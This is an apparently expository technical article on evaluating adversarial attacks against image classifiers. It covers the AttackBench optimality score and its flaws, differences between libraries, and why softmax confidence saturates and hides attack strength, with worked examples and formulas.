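$$A_a=\int_0^{\epsilon_0}\rho_a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min\big(d_a(x),\epsilon_0\big)$$

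This is the mean distance, as in the earlier integral, except that every failure and every distance above $\epsilon_0$ counts as $\epsilon_0$. The experimenter doesn't choose $\epsilon_0$.

It comes from an imaginary best attack. For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found:

$$d_*(x)=\min_a d_a(x)$$

It then sets $\epsilon_0$ to the smallest budget at which this best attack leaves no image correctly classified, which is the largest of the $d_*(x)$. If $A_*$ is the best attack's area and $\rho$ is the model's clean accuracy, the local optimality of attack $a$ on that model is

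$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A_a}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A_*}$$

The term $\rho\,\epsilon_0$ is the area of a box, the area that an attack would get if it never caused a new error. An attack that finds nothing scores 0, and one that matches the best known distance on every image scores 1. (The conference version of the paper prints the term as $\rho(\epsilon_0)\cdot\epsilon_0$, with robust accuracy at $\epsilon_0$. Under the best attack that accuracy is zero, so the box would vanish. The text around the equation and the extended version both use clean accuracy.)

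Global optimality is the average of these scores over the $M$ models for a dataset:

$$\bar\xi_a=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\xi_{a,m}$$

### What the score rewards

The local score is easier to understand after a little algebra. Substituting the sums for the areas gives

$$\xi_a=\frac{\sum_x \max\big(\epsilon_0-d_a(x),\,0\big)}{\sum_x \big(\epsilon_0-d_*(x)\big)}$$

where both sums run over the images that the model first got right. An attack earns credit on an image for every bit by which its distance is below $\epsilon_0$, and the score is its share of the credit available.

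In the four-image example, the best distances are 1, 1, 1 and 3, so $\epsilon_0=3$. The available credit is 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6. A earns all 6, so it scores 1. B needs a change of 3 on every image, so it earns nothing and scores 0. Yet B breaks all four images at a budget of 3, while A breaks only three.

The fourth image sets $\epsilon_0$, so the area stops exactly where B starts to succeed on that image, and B's success there adds nothing to its score. A would still score 1 if it needed a change of 90 on that image or failed completely. In general, success on the hardest image cannot add to any attack's score.

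With 10,000 images, losing the credit for one hardly matters, but that image still sets $\epsilon_0$ for all the others, which can matter a lot. If we add a fifth image on which both A and B need a change of 9, then $\epsilon_0=9$, the available credit is 30, and A and B earn 24 each. Adding an attack C that needs a change of 4 on all five images then lowers $\epsilon_0$ to 4.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
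| Four images | 1 | 0 | |
| Five images | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Five images, with C in the benchmark | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

C scores 0, although it is the only attack that breaks all five images at a budget of 4. Adding C also breaks the tie between A and B, even though their results haven't changed. If B had been slightly ahead of A before, adding C would have reversed their order.

The size of $\epsilon_0$ also affects how far apart the scores are. Suppose the best distances average 1 and an attack's distances average 1.2, with none above $\epsilon_0$. The attack scores 3.8/4, or 95%, if $\epsilon_0$ is 5, and 0.8/1, or 80%, if $\epsilon_0$ is 2, although its changes are 20% larger than the best ones in both cases. A score of 95% therefore doesn't mean that the changes are within 5% of the smallest known. Cinà and colleagues intended something like this dependence on $\epsilon_0$, since they wanted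 an attack to lose less on models that are harder to fool, but it makes the scores hard to convert into distances.

### Which attacks scored highest

These are the top three attacks in each norm by global optimality, using each attack's best implementation. Cinà and colleagues published this ranking in April 2025.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3%, VFGA 80.2% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5%, VFGA 71.2% |
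| $L_1$ | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD 90.9%, FMN 90.4% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3%, APGD-T 94.8% |
| $L_2$ | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9%, APGD-T 92.2% | DDN 98.6%, APGD-T 98.1%, BIM 97.3% |
| $L_\infty$ | APGD-T 97.6%, APGD 97.5%, BIM 94.6% | APGD-T 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2%, FMN 98.2% |

APGD, APGD-T and BIM are fixed-budget attacks, and the rest are minimum-norm attacks. Neither kind is better overall. In $L_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, the top four are all fixed-budget attacks (PGD is fourth, with 93.2%), even though the benchmark measures how small a change each attack can find. In $L_0$, minimum-norm attacks take the first three places.

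This is less surprising given how the minimum-norm attacks work. DDN and FMN take gradient steps within a budget that they enlarge or shrink as they go. AttackBench does much the same for APGD, but searches over budgets from outside the attack.

Many of the gaps between the top attacks are too small to be meaningful. In $L_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, APGD-T was ahead of APGD on three models and behind on two. The differences ranged from +1.5 to −2.8 points and averaged 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.8. σ-zero's lead of 12 to 13 points over the next attack in $L_0$ is much more convincing.

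BIM did better than Carlini–Wagner under this protocol. In $L_2$, the per-model CIFAR-10 scores reported by Cinà and colleagues average 88.3% for the best BIM implementation and 81.8% for the best Carlini–Wagner implementation. Most of the difference comes from the defended networks, since the two attacks score 97.4% and 96.0% on the undefended one. The gap is much larger in $L_\infty$, where the averages are 94.6% and 63.0%. There, AdvLib's implementation of Carlini–Wagner scored 94.9% on C5 but only 0.6% on C3. It fooled both models on every image, but the changes it made to fool C3 were so large that its score was close to zero.

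The Carlini–Wagner attack ran with default settings, except that its search for $c$ had to fit into 2,000 passes. Brendel and colleagues had found that its results were very sensitive to both settings and repetitions. The comparison is useful for someone who wants to run the attack with default settings and about 1,000 steps, but it is weaker evidence of what the attack can do when tuned.

Attacks can rank differently by running time. On ImageNet in $L_1$, the original APGD code scored slightly higher than PDPGD but took 1,086 seconds against 339, despite using fewer passes. One likely reason is that only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different budget for each image in a batch, so with other code the budget search has to handle images separately or in smaller groups. On C1 in $L_\infty$, the original APGD took 712 seconds and AdvLib's version took 264, with about the same number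 of passes and nearly the same score.

Some attacks reach fairly high scores with very few passes. TrustRegion, which adapts its step size to how well a linear approximation of the model holds, scored 84.9% on C1 in $L_\infty$ with 24 passes per image, while APGD scored 99.0% with about 1,900. A ranking at 2,000 passes doesn't show which attack would lead at 50 passes.

Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all of the best attacks rescale the gradient, so that the length of a step doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. None of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size, though BIM, which does, came third in two of the eight lists. Because the attacks differ in many ways, comparing them can't show how much each feature contributes.

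### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of library often mattered more than the choice of attack. The table gives global optimality on CIFAR-10 for some of the largest gaps. ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Where the paper doesn't give an average, the table shows the mean of the five model scores.

| Attack | Higher-scoring version | Lower-scoring version |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, $L_1$ | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
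| BIM, $L_2$ | Foolbox, 88.3% | ART, 22.6% |
| FMN, $L_2$ | AdvLib, 90.8% | Foolbox, 53.9% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | Torchattacks, 83.0% | AdvLib, 54.7% |
| APGD, $L_\infty$ | Original code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |

Many of the top-scoring implementations come from AdvLib and Foolbox, but each library also has a poor implementation of at least one attack, so choosing a good library doesn't guarantee a good implementation.

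Cinà and colleagues traced the APGD gap to the default number of random starts, which is five in ART and one in the original code. If all five starts run in full, each step of the budget search takes about 1,000 passes, so two steps use up the whole allowance. In $L_1$ the search begins at a budget of 10, so it might test only 10 and 5, even if 2 would have worked.

ART's low score comes from combining random restarts with a budget search and a query limit, which isn't really a bug. Restarts usually make an attack stronger when the experimenter tests a single budget with no query limit, and ART's version might do as well as the original in that setting. The drop in score also varies a lot by model. In $L_2$, ART's APGD scored 95.8% on C1, close to the original's 97.9%, but only 54.3% on C5, where the original scored 96.0%.

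*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short follow-up without new experiments, uses this gap as its main warning about untested code. It attributes the 90.9% to AdvLib's version of APGD. But the earlier paper attributes it to the original code, and AdvLib's scores on the five models average only about 81%.

Some implementations also use more passes than they need. ART computes the gradient of the Carlini–Wagner loss with two backward passes, one for each of the loss's two logits, when one pass would be enough. On C5 in $L_2$, ART's Carlini–Wagner attack scored 68.8%, compared with 94.4% for AdvLib's. The original code of FAB, a minimum-norm attack, has the same inefficiency.

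There were also plain programming errors:

- The original code of the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless it first finds a misclassified starting point for every image.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool can crash on an out-of-range class number.
- Torchattacks' FAB crashes in $L_1$, because the code has no case for that norm.
- Foolbox's FMN crashes in $L_0$ during the projection step.

A version that runs normally but returns changes much larger than necessary is more dangerous than one with visible errors like these, because it makes the model look robust.

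### The ImageNet gap between two versions of APGD

On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues report global optimality of 95.9% in $L_2$ and 97.0% in $L_\infty$ for AdvLib's APGD, but only 36.2% and 39.1% for the original code. They note that the original uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss, a logit margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Changing the loss can make this much difference when softmax saturates.

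The CIFAR-10 results make this explanation less certain. On that dataset, the original code with cross-entropy scored slightly higher than AdvLib's version, 92.9% against 90.8% in $L_2$ and 97.5% against 96.2% in $L_\infty$. These results include the undefended network, where one might expect cross-entropy to have the most trouble. Cross-entropy may cause problems only on the ImageNet models, but the two versions could also differ in other ways that matter there.

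The paper's ranking is also inconsistent on this point. It groups implementations that "yield similar results", and for $L_2$ on ImageNet it lists the original and AdvLib versions of APGD together at 95.9%. If the original scored 36.2%, it doesn't belong in that entry. For $L_\infty$, the ranking lists only AdvLib's version, which is consistent with the text. Running AdvLib's APGD with cross-entropy on the same four models would show how much of the gap comes from the loss.

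### How far to trust the scores

The best attack in the formula is only the best that these implementations found. Marro and Lombardi showed that, on small networks, seven attacks combined came within a few percent of the true minimum distance, so a combination of dozens may be a good reference for ordinary models. It is probably a poor one for C4, because AttackBench includes only gradient attacks, and the black-box attack Square had already found many errors that such attacks miss on this kind of network. AdvLib's APGD score of 95.8% on C4 in $L_\infty$ therefore shows only that it nearly matched the other gradient attacks.

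The reference is also weaker when fewer attacks contribute to it. Only six implementations contributed to the $L_0$ reference, so σ-zero could score 99.8% on ImageNet just by outperforming the other five on nearly every image. For ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues dropped many implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10, leaving 9 in $L_2$ instead of 42. This may partly explain why most of the leading ImageNet scores are higher.

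Changing the set of models can change the ranking too. In $L_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, AdvLib's FAB scored between 96.6% and 98.4% on four models and 0.6% on C4. Its average is 78.3%, well outside the top five, but without C4 it would be 97.8%, ahead of BIM and in third place. ALMA, another minimum-norm attack, had the highest $L_2$ score on C5 and tied for the highest on C1, but it missed the top five because it scored 62.5% on C3 and 37.6% on C4. The average is useful for choosing one attack to run on an unknown model. Scores on similar models are more useful to someone who already knows that the model's gradients work normally.

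Default settings greatly affected the Brendel–Bethge attack's results. In its inventors' tests, it found smaller $L_2$ changes than Carlini–Wagner or DDN. In AttackBench, Foolbox's version scored 30.9% in $L_2$, among the worst. On C1 it made 634 forward passes per image and no backward passes, so it apparently used them all looking for a starting image and never started following the decision boundary. On C3 in $L_\infty$, where it did make backward passes, it scored 90.7%.

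A more basic problem is that the reported scores of attacks that often failed can contradict the formula. Torchattacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass on each CIFAR-10 model, so it can't have attacked anything. Its reported success rates, from 5.2% on C1 to 61.0% on C2, presumably count the images these models misclassify without an attack. By the formula, its local optimality should be 0, but the extended paper reports values between 56% and 71%, depending on the model and the norm.

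On C3, ART's Brendel–Bethge attack in $L_\infty$ succeeded on 13.7% of images and scored 0.7%, while the APGD version that did nothing "succeeded" on 10.1% and scored 61.7%. Brendel–Bethge should have scored higher, since it broke some images and APGD broke none. The software seems to mishandle attacks that find no errors, and it may also score some that find only a few too highly. Most of the attacks in the top three succeeded on more than 97% of images, so this shouldn't affect them much. The clearest exception is VFGA on ImageNet, which came third in $L_0$ with a success rate of only 63.6%.

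Members of the AttackBench team invented several of the attacks that did well, including σ-zero, DDN and FMN, and two members wrote AdvLib. The team released its code, so others can repeat the tests. They also point out that because the models and test images are public, someone could tune an attack to the benchmark or even store the answers in the attack. They suggest checking for this with a hidden set of images.

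AttackBench saves each attack's distances in a file, so a developer can add a new attack by running it, updating the smallest known distance for each image and recomputing every attack's score, without running the old attacks again. In August 2025 the AttackBench website listed the same 20 attacks and nine models as the paper, and the Python package by Cinà and colleagues has since added the SuperDeepFool attack. Each addition can change the old scores, as attack C did in the five-image example. A global optimality score therefore needs a date and a list of the attacks it was computed from, and scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable. The distances themselves stay the same when new attacks are added.

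## What does softmax confidence hide about an adversarial example?

AttackBench ranks attacks by the size of the changes they find, not by the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Many other papers call an adversarial example strong if the classifier gives the wrong class a high softmax probability, and weak if the probability is low. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) argued in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* that this is a poor measure of strength. Confidence can also affect which examples get tested. On the paper's poster, Ozbulak and colleagues describe a common routine in which an experimenter makes adversarial examples on one model, discards those with low confidence, and tests a defence with the rest.

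### The two lemmas

Their first lemma is about attacks that keep running after the top class's probability has rounded to 1. Raising that class's logit further leaves the probability at 1. An iterative attack may reach this point early and continue for hundreds of steps, producing images that all have the same confidence. Ozbulak and colleagues call such images "over-optimized".

The second lemma is about attacks that raise the logits of several classes together. The top class's probability can fall even as its logit rises, if another class's logit rises more. An attack can give two wrong classes very high logits while the confidence stays just above 0.5, or do the same with three while it stays just above a third.

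The table shows both effects for a three-class classifier using 32-bit arithmetic, a common number format for neural networks. The attacker wants the classifier to predict the first class.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Top logit | Logit margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999 | 10 | 10 |
| 20, 0, 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 100, 0, 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100, 99.6, 0 | 0.60 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 1010, 1000, 1000 | 0.9999 | 1010 | 10 |

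Raising the top logit from 20 to 100 doesn't change the confidence. If the second logit then rises to 99.6, the confidence drops to 0.60, even though a top logit of only 10 can give a confidence of 0.9999.

### Where the rounding happens

Standard software first subtracts the largest logit from every logit, because $e^z$ is too large for a 32-bit float once $z$ passes about 88.7. The logits 20, 0 and 0 become 0, −20 and −20, and the softmax denominator is $1+2e^{-20}$, or about 1.000000004. The next 32-bit float above 1 is about 1.00000012, so the sum rounds to 1 and the first class's computed probability is exactly 1. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this loss of the small terms "Softmax Collapse".

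The point at which it happens is easiest to give in log-odds. For a class $t$ with probability $p_t$, the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=Z_t-\log\sum_{j\neq t}e^{Z_j}$$

so a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the thresholds for three number formats. (They call the log-odds the "logit margin", but the quantity takes all the other classes into account and not just the highest.) The half-precision figure below follows from the rounding error that Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, list for that format, and the two figures for printed percentages are simple arithmetic.

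| Format | Log-odds above which the confidence becomes 1 or 100% |
|---|---:|
| Printed as a whole percentage | 5.3 |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format for neural networks | 5.5 |
| Standard 16-bit half precision | 7.6 |
| Printed as a percentage with two decimals | 9.9 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 |

Rounding confidence scores for a results table can therefore hide differences that 32-bit numbers still capture. Switching to 64-bit numbers won't help if the paper then prints the scores as "100%".

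The softmax code can still be accurate. Blanchard and colleagues showed that the usual formulas compute the probabilities with only a small relative error. If the true probability is 0.999999996, the closest 32-bit number is 1. But rounding to 1 loses the size of $1-p$, and comparing two very confident predictions requires it.

In exact arithmetic the first lemma's effect would disappear, since a higher top logit always gives a higher probability, but the increase soon becomes tiny. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) gives the slope as $p(1-p)$ and points out that, above a confidence of about 0.99, an image gets nearly the same score as one ten times as far from the decision boundary. If the logits grow in proportion to the distance, the tenfold increase raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 46 but the confidence only from 0.99 to almost exactly 1.

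The proof of the first lemma also simplifies how computers store numbers. It assumes a fixed number of decimal places, so that when the top probability rounds to 1, all the others round to 0. But 32-bit floating point rounds 0.999999996 to 1 and can still store numbers as small as $10^{-38}$. For the logits 20, 0 and 0, the other two probabilities are $2\times10^{-9}$ each, so the output still contains the information lost when the top probability rounds to 1.

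### When two wrong classes share the probability

The second effect doesn't depend on rounding. The confidence for 100, 99.6 and 0 is $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or 0.60, however many digits the computer keeps.

The lemma is too broad as Ozbulak and colleagues state it, though. Take the earlier photograph with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship. Raise the cat logit by 1 and the dog logit by 1.01. The dog logit has risen more, so by the lemma the cat probability shouldn't go up, but it rises from 0.867 to 0.875, because cat and dog have both pulled away from ship. In general, let the top logit rise by $a$ and a rival's by a larger amount $b$, with the other logits unchanged. The top probability falls only if

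$$p_r\,(e^{\,b-a}-1)>p_o\,(1-e^{-a})$$

where $p_r$ is the rival's probability before the change and $p_o$ is the combined probability of the remaining classes. If $p_o$ is almost zero, this always holds. In the images that Ozbulak and colleagues made, two of the 1,000 classes had nearly all the probability, so the lemma works there. One series starts from a photograph that a ResNet-50 labelled "apple" with a confidence of 0.95. Its adversarial versions have higher and higher top logits but lower and lower confidence.

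Whether a confidence of 0.60 is misleading depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose the logits are 100, 99.6 and 0, which gives the top class a confidence of 0.60, and the third class is the true one. If the attack was targeted at the first class, 0.60 is a fair description, since a small disturbance could change the label to the second class. If the attack was untargeted, 0.60 is misleading, because either wrong class counts as a success and the true class's logit is 100 below the top one. The true class's probability, about $2\times10^{-44}$, reflects that gap. For untargeted attacks, then, much of the second problem goes away if the experimenter looks at the probability of the true class instead of the top one.

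Ozbulak and colleagues say that the Carlini–Wagner attack raises two classes in this way, but its margin loss rewards lowering the highest rival logit. To make their two-class images, they used a different update that adds the gradients of both logits and takes a larger step for whichever class is behind. Low confidence after an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack usually occurs because $\kappa=0$ lets the attack stop near the boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) likewise found very small logit margins for adversarial examples near the boundary of robust models.

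### The "radio" images

Ozbulak and colleagues showed the first effect on a real network. They started from a photograph that a ResNet-50 labelled "arctic fox" with a confidence of 0.99 and made three adversarial versions of it. The network labelled all three "radio" with a confidence of 1, but their "radio" logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. Across the genuine images in the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit was about 52 for any class and about 23 for "radio".

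Softmax confidence is the same for all three images, although one image's top logit is 40 times another's. It also doesn't show that a logit of 4,000 is about 77 times the highest logit from any genuine image.

But the attack followed the gradient of the "radio" logit with no limit on the size of the change, except that pixel values had to stay between 0 and 255. Ozbulak and colleagues say that including a distance term would make the perturbation subtler without changing the logits or confidence, but would take more computation. That can't be right for a tight budget, because by the same linear estimate as for FGSM, an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can raise a logit with gradient $g$ by only about $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. However, the rounding problem doesn't require a logit anywhere near 4,000, since log-odds of 17 are enough in 32-bit arithmetic.

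### A comparison that depends on the measure

A year later, in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) made 1,000 adversarial examples for a ResNet-50 with BIM, which they call I-FGS, and with the $L_2$ version of Carlini–Wagner at $\kappa=40$. They ran each attack for 100 steps and plotted how the average highest logit and its softmax confidence changed.

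| Measure | Which attack was ahead |
|---|---|
| How soon the confidence reached 100% | I-FGS |
| Confidence at the end | Neither |
| Highest logit | Carlini–Wagner |

I-FGS and Carlini–Wagner both reached full confidence after only a few steps, and their logits then kept rising. Someone who looked only at confidence would conclude that I-FGS was slightly faster and otherwise just as good, even though Carlini–Wagner ranks first by logits.

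Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the lower logits of I-FGS to its use of the gradient's sign, which discards the differences between pixels and moves them all by the same amount. They attribute the slower rise in Carlini–Wagner's confidence to its search process and "multi-class" nature. The search is a plausible reason, but the loss doesn't try to raise a second class. Step size may matter more, as it did when Ozbulak and colleagues later compared losses with equal multipliers.

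The value of $\kappa$ explains the tie in confidence. At $\kappa=40$, the Carlini–Wagner attack optimizes for a logit margin of 40. With 1,000 classes, that margin gives log-odds of at least 33, because the other 999 classes can lower the log-odds by at most $\log 999$, or 6.9. The confidence then rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The experimenter therefore more or less chooses the final confidence by choosing $\kappa$.

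However, $\kappa$ limits only the reward for a larger margin and puts no limit on the top logit itself. If the top logit is 300, the runner-up may be at 260, or the optimiser may have overshot. A plot of the highest logit can't distinguish these cases. The paper also gives no distances for the two sets of images, so Carlini–Wagner may have reached higher logits by changing the images more. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of measure can change the ranking, but weak evidence that Carlini–Wagner is the stronger attack. (Whether high logits help an adversarial example fool other models is a separate question.)

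### Raw logits have no fixed zero or scale

Reporting the top logit instead of the confidence avoids the rounding but creates other problems. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 1,000 to each of the logits 10, 0 and 0 makes the top logit 101 times as large without changing the prediction. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a related problem with methods that use logits to explain a classifier's decision. Someone can alter the explanations without altering the model's output probabilities.

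In practice, the zero point of the logits isn't completely arbitrary. The gradients of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits sum to zero, so ordinary training doesn't push the last layer to raise or lower all the classes together. It is therefore reasonable to compare top logits of 4,000 and 52 when both come from the same ResNet-50. Comparing top logits between two networks is much less meaningful.

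The logit margin solves the problem of the zero, because a constant added to both logits cancels. It doesn't solve the problem of scale. Multiplying all the logits by a positive number leaves the label unchanged but alters the margin and the confidence. For the cat photograph:

| Logits for cat, dog and ship | Confidence in cat | Margin of cat over dog |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.665 | 1 |
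| 5, 3, 1 | 0.867 | 2 |
| 10, 6, 2 | 0.982 | 4 |

All three classifiers would give every image the same label, and the same changes would fool them. Even if an attack produced the same adversarial image for all three, their confidence in it would differ. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses this as a defence. It multiplies each input's logits by a random factor, which misleads attackers who rely on the reported scores but leaves the label unchanged.

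Logit scales differ between models. When Ozbulak and colleagues plotted the logits of correctly classified images in 2019, the distributions varied between datasets and classes, and they were very different for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet classes, so a logit margin of 20 may be normal for one network and extreme for another.

Dividing the attack's median margin by the median margin of clean images on the same model cancels any scaling factor exactly. Comparing the "radio" images with the highest genuine logit is a similar but less formal method. The ratio doesn't measure how large a change is needed to fool the model, so it can't replace a distance.

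### Margin or log-odds?

The margin and the log-odds both ignore a constant added to all the logits. They differ in how they treat the other classes. The margin uses only the closest rival, and the log-odds combine all of them:

$$\text{margin}-\log(K-1)\;\le\;\text{log-odds}\;\le\;\text{margin}$$

for $K$ classes. The gap can be at most 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. On ImageNet, a margin of 5 can therefore go with a confidence of 0.993, if there is one serious rival, or 0.13, if the other 999 classes are tied.

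The margin is the better measure of whether a targeted attack has succeeded, because it is positive exactly when the target class wins. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 0.5, but when there are more than two classes, a class can win with a lower probability, such as 0.3, where the log-odds are −0.85. Log-odds have the advantage of a scale that doesn't stop at 1, and a reader can convert them to and from confidence because the two contain the same information. For the same reason, log-odds don't remove the limitation in the second lemma. The logits 100, 99.6 and 0 give log-odds of 0.4, which is equivalent to a confidence of 0.60.

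How the program computes the log-odds also matters. The table shows four methods using 32-bit numbers. Apart from the clamp, they would give the same results in exact arithmetic.

| Log-odds computed from | 10, 0, 0 | 20, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The top probability alone | 9.3 | infinite | infinite |
| The top probability, capped at 0.999999 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| All the probabilities | 9.3 | 19.3 | about 99, or infinite |
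| The logits | 9.3 | 19.3 | 99.3 |

Capping the probability avoids a division by zero but sets a new upper limit on the log-odds. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses this cap when it plots log-odds, so every value above 13.8 appears as 13.8. The third method adds up the other classes' probabilities instead of subtracting the top one from 1. It works until those probabilities become too small to store, and that limit depends on how the hardware treats numbers below about $10^{-38}$.

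*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) tested several of these choices on another problem, working out whether a given image was in a model's training set. When the confidence was very high, adding up the other probabilities was more stable than subtracting the confidence from 1. In one version of the attack, replacing the cross-entropy with log-odds raised the share of training images identified from 1.3% to 4.7%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In another version, the share rose only from 1.7% to 1.9%. The logit margin worked about as well as log-odds, and the paper recommends it when the logits are available because it is simpler to compute. These results don't concern adversarial examples, but they show that differences among very confident predictions can be useful.

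Software that works with log-probabilities can have this problem too. Barron and colleagues give the example of the logits 9, −9 and −9, for which the standard functions return a log-probability of exactly 0 for the first class instead of about −0.00000003. The cause is again the sum of 1 and a tiny number. Their fix leaves the largest logit out of the sum and uses log1p, which computes $\log(1+s)$ accurately for small $s$. Blanchard and colleagues had already recommended log1p for this purpose in 2019.

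An experimenter can compute log-odds directly from the logits by taking the logit of the chosen class and subtracting the log-sum-exp of the others (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials). This avoids computing a probability that could round to 1, but the logits themselves must be precise enough. In bfloat16, numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart and numbers near 4,000 are 16 apart, so a network that outputs logits in that format may already have rounded away a small margin between classes.

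### How recent papers report confidence

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) calls the target class's softmax probability "a standard indicator of attack strength". Its attack starts from a black image and changes one random pixel value at a time, keeping a change only if the classifier's confidence in the target class rises. This produces "fooling images", which look like nothing to a person, rather than altered photographs. The paper compares SPOOF with two older evolutionary attacks by median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The log-odds below are converted from its figures and compare SPOOF with the better of the two older attacks in each case.

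| Classifier | Best older attack | SPOOF | Log-odds, older | Log-odds, SPOOF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 99.91% | 96.85% | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.82% | 98.02% | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.49% | 99.61% | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16, retrained on fooling images | 99.95% | 99.99% | 7.6 | 9.2 |

The attacks rank in the same order in percentage points and in log-odds, but the relative sizes of the gaps between them differ. SPOOF leads by 16.2 percentage points on ResNet-50 and trails by only 3.1 on AlexNet, yet in log-odds the AlexNet gap is larger, at 3.6 against 2.4. On the retrained transformer, a lead of 0.04 percentage points corresponds to 1.6 in log-odds, although rounding in the printed 99.99% makes that figure uncertain by more than half a unit. None of these medians is close to the 32-bit limit, so the distortion comes from values crowding near 100%, not from lost digits.

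The conversion works because Gupta and colleagues used medians. Log-odds always rise with confidence, so the same image is in the middle on both scales. A mean can't be converted this way, because an average confidence of 0.95 may mean that every image is at 0.95, or that nine in ten are at 1 and the rest at 0.5.

Not every study requires high confidence for an attack to succeed. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) counts an attack on a digit that the classifier still labels correctly as a success if the two highest probabilities are within a set distance of each other. With one of its two fitness functions, more than 50,000 of the generated images were correctly classified but had a gap below 0.1. This gap is hard to interpret on its own because similar gaps can correspond to very different logit margins. Probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46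 are nearly tied, with a gap of 0.08 and a logit margin of 0.16, while probabilities of 0.15 and 0.06 have a gap of 0.09 but a margin of 0.92.

Other papers use confidence only as a supplement or leave it out. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) compares its attack with FGSM mainly by misclassification rate (73% against 52% at the chosen settings). It also notes that FGSM doesn't generally reduce the confidence for a specific class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* uses accuracy, success rate and mean squared error, but no confidence score. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the logit margin as a common measure for choosing which training images to attack. This margin is the true class's logit minus the highest wrong logit, so its sign is the reverse of an attacker's margin.

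Confidence can still contain a lot of information about an attack. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compared the top softmax probability on clean images and on PGD-attacked images, using 14 models. It reports the AUROC, here the chance that a random clean image has higher confidence than a random attacked one, with ties counting half. The AUROC was 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023 at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, so at the largest budget the attacked image almost always had the higher confidence. If all the confidences had rounded to 1, the AUROC would have been 0.5, so saturation hadn't removed the difference between clean and attacked images. Saturation could still have hidden differences among the attacked images, which are what matter when comparing two attacks.

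## Does an attack look weaker when its loss is computed from probabilities?

An attack can use softmax probabilities in the loss it optimises, and an experimenter can use them to score the finished image. These choices are independent. For example, papers often report softmax confidence for Carlini–Wagner even though it optimises a logit margin, and an experimenter can report logit margins for BIM, which optimises cross-entropy.

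Saturation does more harm in the loss than in the reported confidence. If a reported confidence has rounded to 1, the experimenter can run the stored image through the network again and read the logits. But rounding in the loss may have made the attack move the image in a poor direction or not at all, and scoring the image differently afterward can't correct that.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

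For the true class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $-Z_y+\log\sum_j e^{Z_j}$. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla J=-\nabla Z_y+\sum_j p_j\nabla Z_j=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,(\nabla Z_i-\nabla Z_y)$$

The second step works because the probabilities sum to 1. Each term in brackets is the direction in which the logit of class $i$ rises fastest relative to the logit of the true class. The weights are the probabilities of the wrong classes, so they add up to $1-p_y$.

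For the photograph with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship, an untargeted attack follows

$$0.117\,(\nabla Z_{dog}-\nabla Z_{cat})+0.016\,(\nabla Z_{ship}-\nabla Z_{cat})$$

which mostly pushes the image towards "dog". Now multiply all the logits by 20, to get 100, 60 and 20. This leaves every label unchanged, but the two weights fall to about $4\times10^{-18}$ and $2\times10^{-35}$. The gradient has almost vanished. A margin loss doesn't have this problem, because its gradient is just $\nabla Z_{dog}-\nabla Z_{cat}$, with no probability in front.

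A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the target class $t$, so it moves along

$$\sum_{i\neq t}p_i\,(\nabla Z_t-\nabla Z_i)$$

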